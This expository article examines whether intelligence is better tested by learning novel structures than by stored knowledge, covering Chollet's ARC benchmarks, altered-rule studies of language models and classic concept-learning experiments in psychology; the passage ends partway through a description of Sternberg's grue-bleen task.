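# Testing intelligence by the learning of new concepts rather than stored knowledge

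## What does it mean to test learning rather than knowledge?

Most examinations measure what a person already knows or can do, and most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) do the same for machines. Some researchers hold that a test of intelligence should instead give the test-taker an unfamiliar structure, such as a rule, a game or a small language, and measure how efficiently the test-taker learns and uses it. A *novel structure* is any system of rules, objects or meanings that the test-taker does not know, whether or not somebody made it for the test.

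The AI researcher François Chollet is the best-known advocate of such tests. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, and he published a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with the definition. AI systems now score highly on these tests. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that one system scored 99.9% on the newest version, in the more favourable of two set-ups.

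### An invented operation

"What is the capital of Australia?" is a question about memory. Someone who has never come across the name Canberra cannot work it out, and someone who has come across it needs only to recall it. Now suppose that the author of a test makes up a symbol, ★, which joins two numbers to give a third, and supplies three examples:

1★2 = 4, 3★1 = 7, 0★5 = 5

A test-taker has to find the value of 2★6. Nobody can recall the answer, because ★ had no meaning until the question's author gave it one, so the test-taker has to work out the rule.

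*Acquisition* is working out a novel structure from examples, a description or interaction. Suppose a solver is given 0★5 = 5, 1★2 = 4 and 3★1 = 7, and must find 2★6. The solver might start by noticing that 0★5 equals its right-hand number. The result is 2 more than the right-hand number in 1★2, and 6 more in 3★1. Left-hand numbers of 0, 1 and 3 therefore add 0, 2 and 6, which is twice the left-hand number each time. The rule is a★b = 2a + b, so 2★6 is 10.

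The three examples fit this rule but do not prove it. Among rules of the form pa + qb + r, where p, q and r are fixed numbers, only the one with p = 2, q = 1 and r = 0 fits all three. But infinitely many rules of other forms also fit. One is a★b = 2a + b + a(a − 1)(a − 3), because the extra term is 0 when a is 0, 1 or 3. When a is 2, the extra term is −2, so this rule makes 2★6 equal to 8. An answer key that accepts only 10 therefore assumes that the test-taker will prefer the simplest rule, as the test's author did. People usually do, but they bring that preference to the test rather than learn it from the examples.

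*Manipulation* means using an acquired structure in ways that nobody has shown, such as combining, reversing or extending its rules. For example, a tester might ask which x makes x★3 = 11. All the examples went from two numbers to a result, but this question requires working backwards: 2x + 3 = 11, so x = 4. The tester might also ask whether order matters. It does, since 1★2 is 4 and 2★1 is 5, and algebra shows that swapping the numbers leaves the result unchanged only when they are equal. Grouping matters too: (1★1)★1 is 3★1, or 7, while 1★(1★1) is 1★3, or 5. A test-taker who has only memorized the three examples can't answer these questions.

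A solver can also go beyond the questions it is given. Suppose it notices that 0★b = b for every b, and gives a name to a number that changes nothing. This is a small case of *concept invention*, which means introducing a notion that nobody supplied and that makes a problem easier to describe or solve. The solver can now see at once that 0★(0★(0★8)) is 8. It can also ask whether any number changes nothing when placed on the right. No single number does, because a★e equals a only when e is −a, which varies with a. The same notion applies outside the puzzle, to 0 in ordinary addition and 1 in multiplication.

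Mathematicians have long called such a number an identity element (here a left identity, because it works only from the left). An algebra student who points out that 0 is a left identity for ★ has recalled a concept and applied it well, whereas a child who reaches the same idea without having heard of it has invented it. Both may write the same answer. A grader can use an answer key to check that x = 4, but there is no obvious way to use one to check whether an idea was recalled or invented.

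### What the test-taker brings

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction between two kinds of general intelligence. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason with unfamiliar material, and *crystallised intelligence* is the use of knowledge and procedures already learned. Vocabulary tests measure mainly crystallised ability, and puzzles about patterns of shapes measure mainly fluid ability.

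John Horn, a former student of Cattell, gave an example of a problem that can be solved with either approach. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows school algebra can write x for the shoes of the one-legged patients, add the 100 − x shoes worn by the two-legged patients, and get 100. A child who doesn't know algebra can reason that the one-legged patients wear one shoe each and the two-legged patients average one each, since half wear two and half wear none, so the total is 100. Which ability a problem measures therefore depends partly on the person solving it, and it can change with practice. Someone who used ★ daily for a year would come to answer 2★6 from habit.

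Chollet linked the contrast between skill and the acquisition of skill to Cattell's theory, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes the ARC tests as measures of fluid intelligence. Cattell's distinction and the tests both allow for prior knowledge. Every learner has *priors*, meaning what it knows or assumes before the test, such as a preference for simple rules. The ★ puzzle also relies on numerals, addition and doubling, which people learn at school. Anyone who has entered school mathematics contests will have seen made-up operations before and will know what sort of rule to try. A low score on ★ may reflect poor arithmetic rather than slow learning.

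Chollet's answer was to control for prior knowledge about the world, but not for prior assumptions about how to learn. Those assumptions, such as that causes precede effects or that complicated things have simpler parts, are part of the ability being measured. Knowledge about the world has to be controlled for because one test-taker may have more of it than another. Chollet therefore recommended that test designers state all the knowledge they assume, and assume only what people have without instruction. That rules out language, chess, concepts such as "cat", and even arrows, because people have to learn what arrows mean.

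Chollet based his list of permitted knowledge on the theory of *core knowledge*, developed largely by the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that people have certain basic notions from early life. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) described four systems, for objects, for agents and their goals, for number and for the geometry of places, and suggested a possible fifth for social partners. The evidence came from infants, animals and people in different cultures. Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks, for instance, can represent the whole of a moving object that is partly hidden. Infants can keep track of only about three objects at a time, but they have an approximate sense of number for larger collections. Six-month-olds can tell two sets apart when one has twice as many items as the other, and adults can do so at ratios between 1.15 and 1.3. The Munduruku,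 an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers above three, compare large sets as accurately as educated French adults do.

Researchers are less certain how many core knowledge systems there are and what each contains. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counted six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Chollet adopted four categories (objects and elementary physics, agents and goals, small numbers and elementary arithmetic, geometry and topology) and acknowledged that psychologists had not settled the exact list. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on the newest version of ARC, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) included gravity, momentum and bouncing among the permitted notions but did not list number separately. Test designers therefore partly decide what counts as core knowledge. This may not matter much for comparing adults with machines, because it is more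 important there that every test-taker has a notion than that the notion is truly innate.

A version of ★ without numerals would come closer to this standard. It could show a row of red squares and a row of blue squares, followed by a longer row with two squares for every red one and one for every blue one. The rule would still be 2a + b. A test-taker would need to see objects and compare small quantities, but not to read.

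### Benchmarks and training data

AI researchers usually test systems with a *benchmark*, which Chollet described as a set of inputs with known desired outputs, plus a way to score the system's responses. A benchmark takes few resources to run, other people can repeat it, and every system gets the same questions. Its weakness is that the questions stay the same while developers keep working on their systems.

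Many of the systems that now take these tests are *language models*, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The material a model learns from is its *training data*. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. On ★, a plain language model would produce a number straight away, whereas a reasoning model could try a rule, find that it fails on 3★1 and try another. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the latest language models still did poorly on the original ARC puzzles when they answered without such reasoning.

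*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a system's training data. It is usually a bigger problem when testing models than when testing people. Suppose someone posts the ★ puzzle and its solution on a website, and a developer later collects the page as training data. A model trained on it may then produce 10 without working anything out. ★ is no longer a novel structure for that model, although it still is for nearly all people.

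The usual defence is a *private set*, a group of test tasks that the organisers keep from developers. But some companies let outsiders use a model only through the company's servers, so organisers have to send the tasks there to test it. The ARC organisers keep a separate *semi-private set* for this purpose and show it only to systems under official test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, the organisers report top scores only on the private and semi-private sets, to reduce the risk of contamination and of systems tuned too closely to the tasks that developers can see.

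Repeated scoring can reveal information about a hidden test even if nobody leaks a task. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could have happened to the first ARC benchmark. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers gave out an estimated 10,000 scores. A team could learn only a little from each score about which changes to its program helped on the hidden tasks, but over thousands of scores, programs could gradually become fitted to those 100 tasks. The paper presents this as a substantial risk but does not measure how much it raised any score.

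### Learning under constraint

Advocates of these tests care about how efficiently a system learns, which can't be judged without counting the resources it uses. The simplest resource to count is examples. If a and b can each be any whole number from 0 to 9, there are 100 possible questions about ★. A test-taker who has seen all 100 answers can look up any of them without knowing the rule, but one who has seen only three has to infer the other 97. The original ARC puzzles typically gave two to five examples each, according to Chollet and colleagues.

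Some tests count actions. If the author gave no examples of ★ and instead let the test-taker choose pairs of numbers and see the results, one could try all 100 pairs. A test-taker who suspects a rule of the form pa + qb + r would need only three. The result of 0★0 gives r, and 1★0 and 0★1 then give p and q. Both approaches lead to the right answer, so only counting actions distinguishes them. The interactive version of ARC scores *action efficiency*, or how few actions a system needs in an unfamiliar environment compared with people. The score ignores computation between actions, so a system could compute for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

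The remaining limits are on time and computation, because a fast machine can replace insight with search. A program could find 2a + b by generating every formula in order of length and discarding those that fail on the examples. This takes moments for a short rule, but the number of candidates grows very quickly as formulas get longer, so a cap on computation makes the method impractical for longer rules. ARC's 2026 competition imposed such a cap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran without internet access on four graphics processors for twelve hours and scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for the second version of the benchmark. For commercial systems, which face no such cap, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the score against the cost per task.

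Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence considers only the information a system starts with and the information it receives while learning. He mentioned computation, time, energy and risk as other factors that could be added. A system can learn from few examples while using a lot of electricity, so whether it counts as an efficient learner depends on which of the two the test measures.

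## Why might a test of knowledge fail to measure intelligence?

### Skill, built-in knowledge and practice

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. Earlier researchers had expected that a machine that strong would need general abilities such as planning and judgement. In arguing against measuring intelligence by skill, Chollet explains why they were wrong.

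How well a system does a fixed task depends on how well it learns, what its makers built into it, and how much practice it has had. Enough built-in knowledge or practice can make up for poor learning. A programmer who knows the rule for ★ can type in 2a + b, and the program will answer every question without learning anything. A table of stored answers would do almost as well. Chollet described this by saying that developers can "buy" skill. Unless someone limits the built-in knowledge and the training data, a system with no ability to learn can still get a high score.

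Nobody is born knowing chess openings, and people can play only so many games in a lifetime. Someone who becomes a chess master must therefore have relied largely on abilities that are not specific to chess, such as remembering, planning and learning from mistakes. The same abilities would help with other subjects, so a person's skill is some evidence of general ability. This inference depends on limits that did not apply to Deep Blue. Its engineers used their general intelligence to build a chess-playing machine that lacked general intelligence.

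Programs that learn from practice can also get far more of it than a person could. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, a few teams had found ways to beat it repeatedly.

Chollet concluded that a score on a fixed task measures intelligence only if the tester controls for prior knowledge and experience, and he then expressed this as a formula. By this argument, a skilled machine may be intelligent, but its skill alone doesn't show that it is. Deep Blue is an easy case because it had only one skill. A language model can discuss law, write programs and explain chemistry, and no programmer could have put all of that in by hand. But the model trains on far more text than anyone could read, and broad training data may produce broad skill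 just as chess data produce skill at chess. One way to find out is to give the model a task on which its training data should help less but a general ability should help just as much.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each. One task was adding two-digit numbers. People normally add in base 10, carrying when a column reaches ten. In base 9 they carry at nine, so 15 + 36 is 52 instead of 51. The method is otherwise the same, so someone who understands carrying should be able to adapt it.

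GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, got 100% of 1,000 sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it scored 98.2% and 38.6%. The table gives its step-by-step scores on six of the tasks.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
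| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute is reversed | 100% | 61% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Five unusual word orders | 76% | 66–70% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left once the knights and bishops started in different places. It hadn't simply missed the instruction, because it answered correctly every time Wu and colleagues asked where those pieces now started. In base 9, it could also name the next whole number 90% of the time.

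The difficulty of the altered tasks doesn't explain GPT-4's scores across bases very well. Wu and colleagues conceded that these tasks may have been harder, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra symbol. But GPT-4's accuracy followed how common a base was more closely than how far it lay from 10. Without step-by-step prompting, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which hardly anyone uses.

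People might also do worse in base 9, at least at first. Wu and colleagues expected that people would manage with enough time, but did not test this. They raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% by giving it 16 worked examples, which is evidence against the idea that the model could only recite. They wrote that reasoning and reciting can occur together in varying proportions. On most tasks the models beat chance even under the altered rules, and models that did better under the usual rules tended to do better under the altered ones.

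A second well-known experiment kept the same rules but changed the details. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. If a model had memorized the published problems, it should do worse on the new versions. Most of the 25 models did, though often not by much. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o from 95% to 94.9%.

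Even these modest drops may partly result from how they were measured. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in 4 of those 8. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged that the drops they reported would not be significant under a test that other critics preferred.

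Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the most striking part of the study, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems with such clauses, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%, while Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18%. Several models did no better when they were first shown eight solved versions of the same problem. Some of these mistakes may come from a reasonable habit, since school problems rarely mention a number for no reason. The experiment also had no human comparison group. But subtracting small kiwis from a count of kiwis suggests that the model was following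 the usual form of such problems rather than their meaning.

### Follow-ups on newer models

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 arithmetic problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, collapsed when given distracting context. The stronger models also coped with most changes of wording and layout. The kiwi problem seems to have exposed a weakness of particular models rather than a permanent limit of the technology.

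Harder problems still produced failures. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The mathematics stayed the same, but some versions scrambled the text or ran it down the page. Most of the closed commercial models held up, except Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 52% on average. Some open models fell to 0% on certain transformations. These results reflect reading as much as reasoning, because the test can't show whether a model could solve a question it can't decipher.

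Two other studies come closer to Wu's design. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for right answers) had to reason from rules that contradicted what they had learned. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36%. The models tended to use the familiar fact and ignore the new rule. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five leading models on 80 programming problems in five obscure languages. The best result in any of these languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4, although models could solve all 80 problems in Python.

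The obscure languages in *EsoLang-Bench* are much harder to use than Python, so the gap of almost 90 points is weaker evidence than it seems that the models' skill at programming depended on having seen a great deal of Python. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has eight single-character commands and no named variables, so writing even a short program requires keeping careful track of what is stored where. A good human programmer would be slow in it too. The benchmark therefore tests unfamiliarity and difficulty together, whereas Wu and colleagues had tried to separate them.

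Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because the rules are the same in every position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared three groups of 500 positions. Each position in the first group had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. Positions in the second group came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the third, the researchers scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board, producing legal positions that would hardly ever arise in play. They tested three generations of GPT models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

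All the models played worse as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, they did no better on the scattered positions than a program choosing legal moves at random. That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because an illegal move counted as a lost game and the random program never made one. The illegal moves are more telling, because the models made them much more often in strange positions, even though a bishop moves the same way in any position. Pleiss and colleagues considered this increase in illegal moves their most robust evidence.

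Extra reasoning improved GPT-5's play, although each additional step helped less in unfamiliar positions. The researchers ran Claude and Gemini only at their lowest reasoning settings, so the study gives little evidence of what those models could do with more time. All these experiments predate GPT-6 Astra. They show that familiarity still strongly affected how well models in use in early 2026 performed, particularly when they answered quickly.

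### Knowledge coverage and checkers

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation generalized from such observations in *ARC-AGI-3*, claiming that reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. Programming usually meets both conditions, since the training data contain a great deal of code and a computer can run the result. The paper described human reasoning, by contrast, as not bound by knowledge of a field.

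The foundation had made much the same claim in January. *ARC Prize 2025* supported it with successes from the previous year, including a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a leading programming contest. Those fields meet the two conditions, but showing that the conditions are necessary would require looking at fields that lack one of them. The obscure programming languages are a reasonable example, because a computer can check every answer exactly but training data are scarce. The models did badly in those languages.

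Chollet told Fast Company Middle East, in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that models know more than any person but are poor at recombining what they know, so they are "lost" in a game unlike any they have seen. At the time, the best models were scoring below 1% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score.

The claim in its blunt form has therefore failed. The games came without instructions, their designers had tried to make each one unlike existing games, and a model finished nearly all of them efficiently. This result doesn't affect the claim about checkers, because the games give an exact signal of success by ending a level when the player wins. The claim about knowledge is harder to judge. The newer model may have been better at recombining what it knew, or its training may have included so many similar games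 that it needed little recombination. Chollet had allowed for the second possibility when he spoke of solving the games "without training on millions of games".

Nobody outside a company can easily tell which explanation is right, which makes the claim hard to test. If a model's success in a field is the only evidence that it has enough knowledge of that field, no success could count against the claim. To test it, someone must estimate the coverage beforehand. Pleiss and colleagues did this for chess by counting how often positions occurred in a database, but most fields have no comparable database.

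Chollet cautioned in advance against reading too much into a near-perfect score. He told Fast Company Middle East that each game takes minutes to learn and has very simple causes and effects, whereas people learn about a complicated world over decades. He called success on the games a step in the right direction, but not human-level ability.

People's reasoning also depends on familiar content, so the contrast between people and models is drawn too sharply. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (1982), Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students two versions of a puzzle in which they had to decide which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule had been broken. None of the students chose correctly when the rule was about letters and numbers, but nearly three quarters did when it was about beer and the legal drinking age, although the logic was identical.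 The difference between people and models is one of degree, and altered-rule experiments that test only models can't measure it.

### The case for testing knowledge

One reason to test knowledge is that it results from learning. Cattell, who distinguished fluid from crystallised intelligence, later proposed what psychologists call *investment theory*, in which people build crystallised ability by investing their fluid ability in learning. Crystallised ability also depends on schooling, effort and interest. If two people have had similar opportunities, the one who knows more words has probably learned more from the same experience, so a vocabulary test can be a good indirect measure of learning ability.

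This theory supports knowledge tests for people, but it also explains why Chollet rejected them for machines. An investor's wealth is evidence of skill only if we know how much they started with. Language models start with more training data than any person could read, and the amount differs between models. For the same reason, a vocabulary test works less well for people with unequal schooling.

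Tests that remove knowledge face a deeper objection, because knowledge is part of what makes someone a good learner. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988), Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie had schoolchildren read an account of a baseball game. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered more of it than good readers who knew little. Most learning outside a laboratory also builds on what the learner already knows. A test that removes as much knowledge as possible will not measure the ability to build on a large store of it, which may be what language models do best. Chollet could reply that his aim was to hold knowledge equal so that learners could be compared, not to deny that it helps. That is a good reason for the design, but such tests still sample an unusual kind of learning.

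Some researchers prefer to measure both knowledge and reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on a modern descendant of Cattell's theory and scores ten abilities, worth 10% each. General knowledge is one, and reasoning about unfamiliar problems is another. The rest include mathematics, reading and writing, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

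On Chollet's view, developers could get a good part of that total by adding training data. Reporting the ten scores separately reduces the problem, since readers can see whether a high total comes from knowledge or from reasoning. The problem remains, though, because developers can also train a model on reasoning puzzles. The two approaches differ mainly in their aims. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how much of an educated adult's range of mental abilities a system has, however it acquired them, whereas Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently it acquires more.

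A practical objection is that most paid work depends on knowledge, and an employer may not care whether a system learned to do the work efficiently. ARC Prize accepts that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal, but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. A system that does poorly on unfamiliar puzzles may still be able to do a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* reported in March 2026 that the best models scored below 1% on its games, but also stated that AI agents would transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. Anyone who judged the usefulness or danger of those models by their game scores would have badly underestimated both.

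Part of this dispute is about what "intelligence" means. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient skill acquisition covers everything people mean by the word, but accepts that it is one form of intelligence. This weaker claim is easier to defend than Chollet's definition, and it is enough to justify the tests. A hospital that wants help diagnosing known diseases should test a system's medical knowledge. If a new disease appeared, that knowledge would still be useful, but the hospital would also need to know how quickly the system could learn from the first few patients.

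## How do psychologists test people with invented concepts?

Soviet psychologists studying how children form concepts in the 1920s also had to choose between testing knowledge and testing learning. The usual method was to ask a child what a word meant. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), Lev Vygotsky objected that the answers mostly show how the words a child has learned relate to one another, not how the child's concepts relate to the world. For example, a child may define "uncle" correctly by repeating what an adult said.

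### Blocks with nonsense names

Vygotsky's colleague Leonid Sakharov worked out an alternative in which people had to find out what nonsense words meant. Nobody could know the answers beforehand, just as nobody could know the meaning of ★. Sakharov presented the method at a congress in Moscow in January 1928, four months before he died, and it appeared in print as *On the methods of investigating concepts* (1930).

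The best-known version of the test uses 22 wooden blocks in five colours, six shapes, two heights and two widths. Each block has one of four words on its underside. *Lag* means tall and wide, *bik* flat and wide, *mur* tall and narrow, and *cev* flat and narrow. The names don't depend on colour or shape, although most people notice those first.

The tester mixes up the blocks, keeping the words face down, then turns one over. Suppose it is a tall, narrow triangle marked *mur*. The tester asks the person to pick out all the other blocks that might be *mur*, and the person collects the triangles. The tester then turns over one of the wrong choices, perhaps a flat triangle marked *cev*, and leaves its name showing. The person now knows that *mur* doesn't mean "triangle" and tries again. This goes on until the person has sorted all the blocks into four groups and can explain what each word means.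 Noticing that *mur* blocks are tall isn't enough, because some tall blocks are *lag*.

Vygotsky cared more about how people grouped the blocks than about whether they finished. Young children often made heaps with no consistent principle. Older children might add a second block because it matched the first in colour and a third because it matched the second in shape, so the whole group had no feature in common. Vygotsky concluded that people don't form true concepts until adolescence, when they begin to pick out the relevant features and apply them consistently.

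In *Exploring 'cev', 'bik', 'mur', and 'lag' in the New Millennium*, Towsey repeated the test with 60 people, from three-year-olds to adults, and found a progression consistent with Vygotsky's account. On a scale that allows negative scores, the three-year-olds scored −18% of the maximum, the eight-year-olds 36%, the fifteen-year-olds 85% and the adults 93%. Older people have also had more schooling, so these figures don't isolate learning ability. Comparing people within a narrow age range reduces this problem. In *Intellectual Development of Elementary Schoolchildren and Their Performance on the Vygotsky—Sakharov Method*, Vucicevic and Shumakova (2020) tested 197 children in the first and third years of school and reported a link between how the children approached the blocks and their level of intellectual development.

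### Choosing which examples to see

In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin let participants choose their own evidence, whereas with the blocks the tester chooses it. They laid out 81 cards that differed in four features: the number of figures (one to three), their shape (cross, square or circle), their colour (green, black or red) and the number of borders round the edge (one to three). The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red circles", and pointed out one card that fitted it. The participant then chose cards one at a time and learned after each choice whether the card fitted.

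Suppose the first card has three red circles and two borders. Each of the four features either matters or doesn't, and at least one must matter, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 rules of this kind are possible. A careful participant can change one feature at a time. A card with two red circles and two borders also fits the rule, so the number of figures doesn't matter. A card with three green circles and two borders doesn't fit, so colour matters. Two more cards test shape and borders, for four choices in all.

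Bruner and colleagues called this strategy conservative focusing. Some participants gambled by changing two features at once. If the new card fits, neither feature matters and the participant has saved a turn, but if it doesn't, either or both might matter. Others started from a guess such as "all the red ones", tested it, and tried another if it failed. This strains memory more, because the participant has to remember which guesses earlier cards have ruled out. Participants who used focusing coped better when they had to solve a problem without the cards in front of them.

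Two people who both arrive at the rule "red circles" may have learned it with very different efficiency. Familiar material could interfere with learning. Bruner and colleagues made another set of cards showing adults and children in everyday scenes, and participants tended to cling to rules that made sense as a story.

### Why some concepts are harder than others

In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared how hard different concepts are to learn. They used sets of eight objects that varied in three features with two values each, such as black or white, triangle or square, and large or small. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects for a category, but these fall into six types, because "the white ones" and "the large ones" are the same kind of problem with different features.

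The table gives an example of each type. The third column gives the length of the shortest formula that the psychologist Jacob Feldman later found for each type, counting each mention of a feature as one. The last column gives corrected lengths.

| Type | Example of a category | Feldman's length | Corrected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | White objects | 1 | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 | 4 |
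| III | Small white objects and large squares | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of these features: white, square, small | 6 | 5 |
| V | White objects, but with the large black triangle in place of the large white one | 6 | 6 |
| VI | Objects with none or exactly two of these features: black, triangular, large | 10 | 10 |

Participants saw the objects one at a time, guessed whether each belonged, and learned whether they were right. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest.

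Type II shows why a category can be hard to learn even when its rule is short. Neither colour nor shape helps alone. Half the black objects belong and half the white ones do, for example, and the same is true of each shape. A learner has to consider colour and shape together, but can ignore size. In type VI, even two features are useless without the third. Among the black triangles, for instance, the small one belongs and the large one doesn't.

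Shepard and colleagues found that participants learned type II more easily than type IV, which suggests that they were looking for a rule. If they had simply remembered objects and judged others by their resemblance to those, type IV should have been easier, because its members are more alike: three pairs of them differ in only one feature, compared with two pairs in type II. But in *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures* (2013), Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found that the advantage of type II depends on conditions such as whether the instructions encourage people to look for rules. People's reliance on rules therefore seems to vary with how the experimenter presents the task.

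Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), proposed that the order of difficulty depends on how far each concept's description can be compressed, with less compressible concepts being harder to learn. Describing a category by listing its four objects takes 12 mentions of a feature, three for each object. The list "large white triangle, small white triangle, large white square or small white square" reduces to "white", but the list for Type VI can hardly be shortened.

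To test this more widely, he used 41 types of concept with three or four features. Participants saw drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each invented species, a screen showed every example and every non-example for a fixed time, such as 20 seconds when there were four examples. Participants then classified all the amoebas one by one. They did worse as the shortest formula got longer, and better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. In his commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called this an important result in a restricted domain. Most everyday concepts, such as "furniture", don't have an exact rule to compress.

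Feldman's comparison with Shepard's six types also contained a mistake. Finding the shortest formula is a hard computational problem, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed some shorter formulas, as Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2006). Readers can check type III in the table: "small and white, or large and square" mentions four features and picks out exactly the right objects. Types II and III therefore have equally short formulas, although people found type II easier, so the exact match that Feldman reported disappears. His broader result draws on six families of concepts, of which Shepard's types are only one, so it doesn't depend on them alone.

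The lengths also depend on which logical words a formula may use. Feldman allowed "and", "or" and "not". If "one or the other but not both" also counted as a basic operation, type II would need only two mentions of a feature and type VI only three. Type VI would then look easier than type IV, although people clearly find it harder. The choice of basic operations affects any measure of *description length*, the number of symbols or bits in the shortest description found for something. Feldman's experiments support the claim that people learn more easily when a short rule exists in terms they already find natural.

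### Green, blue, grue and bleen

Shepard and Feldman compared concepts, whereas the psychologist Robert Sternberg compared people to find out whether those who handle new concepts well also do well on intelligence tests. In *Intelligence and Nonentrenchment* (1981) and *Natural, Unnatural, and Supernatural Concepts* (1982), he proposed that intelligence is in large part the ability to learn and reason with new conceptual systems, meaning new kinds of concept rather than more examples of a familiar kind. For example, learning colour words that refer to time requires a new system, while learning the name of another colour adds to a system a person already has.

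Sternberg took such words from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called something *grue* if it is green and people examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they don't. *Bleen* reverses the colours. Before that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds not examined by then are blue. The puzzle is to explain why everyone prefers "green".

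Whether "grue" or "green" seems artificial depends on which words a person grew up with. We define "grue" by combining green and blue with a date, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Relativism* explains that a culture raised with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman argued that "green" differs because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have long used it successfully in predictions. Sternberg called his tasks *nonentrenched* because they used concepts without such a history.

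He simplified Goodman's definitions for his experiment. A grue object looked green in the present and blue in the year 2000, and a bleen object did the reverse. Green and blue objects kept their colour. Participants got one description of an object in the present and another from 2000. Each description was a green dot, a blue dot or one of the four words, which made 6 × 6 = 36 kinds of question. If the second description was a word, the participant had to choose the matching dot, and if it was a dot, the matching word. A word used in the present correctly gave the object's current colour, but the colour it implied for 2000 was only a prediction and could be wrong.

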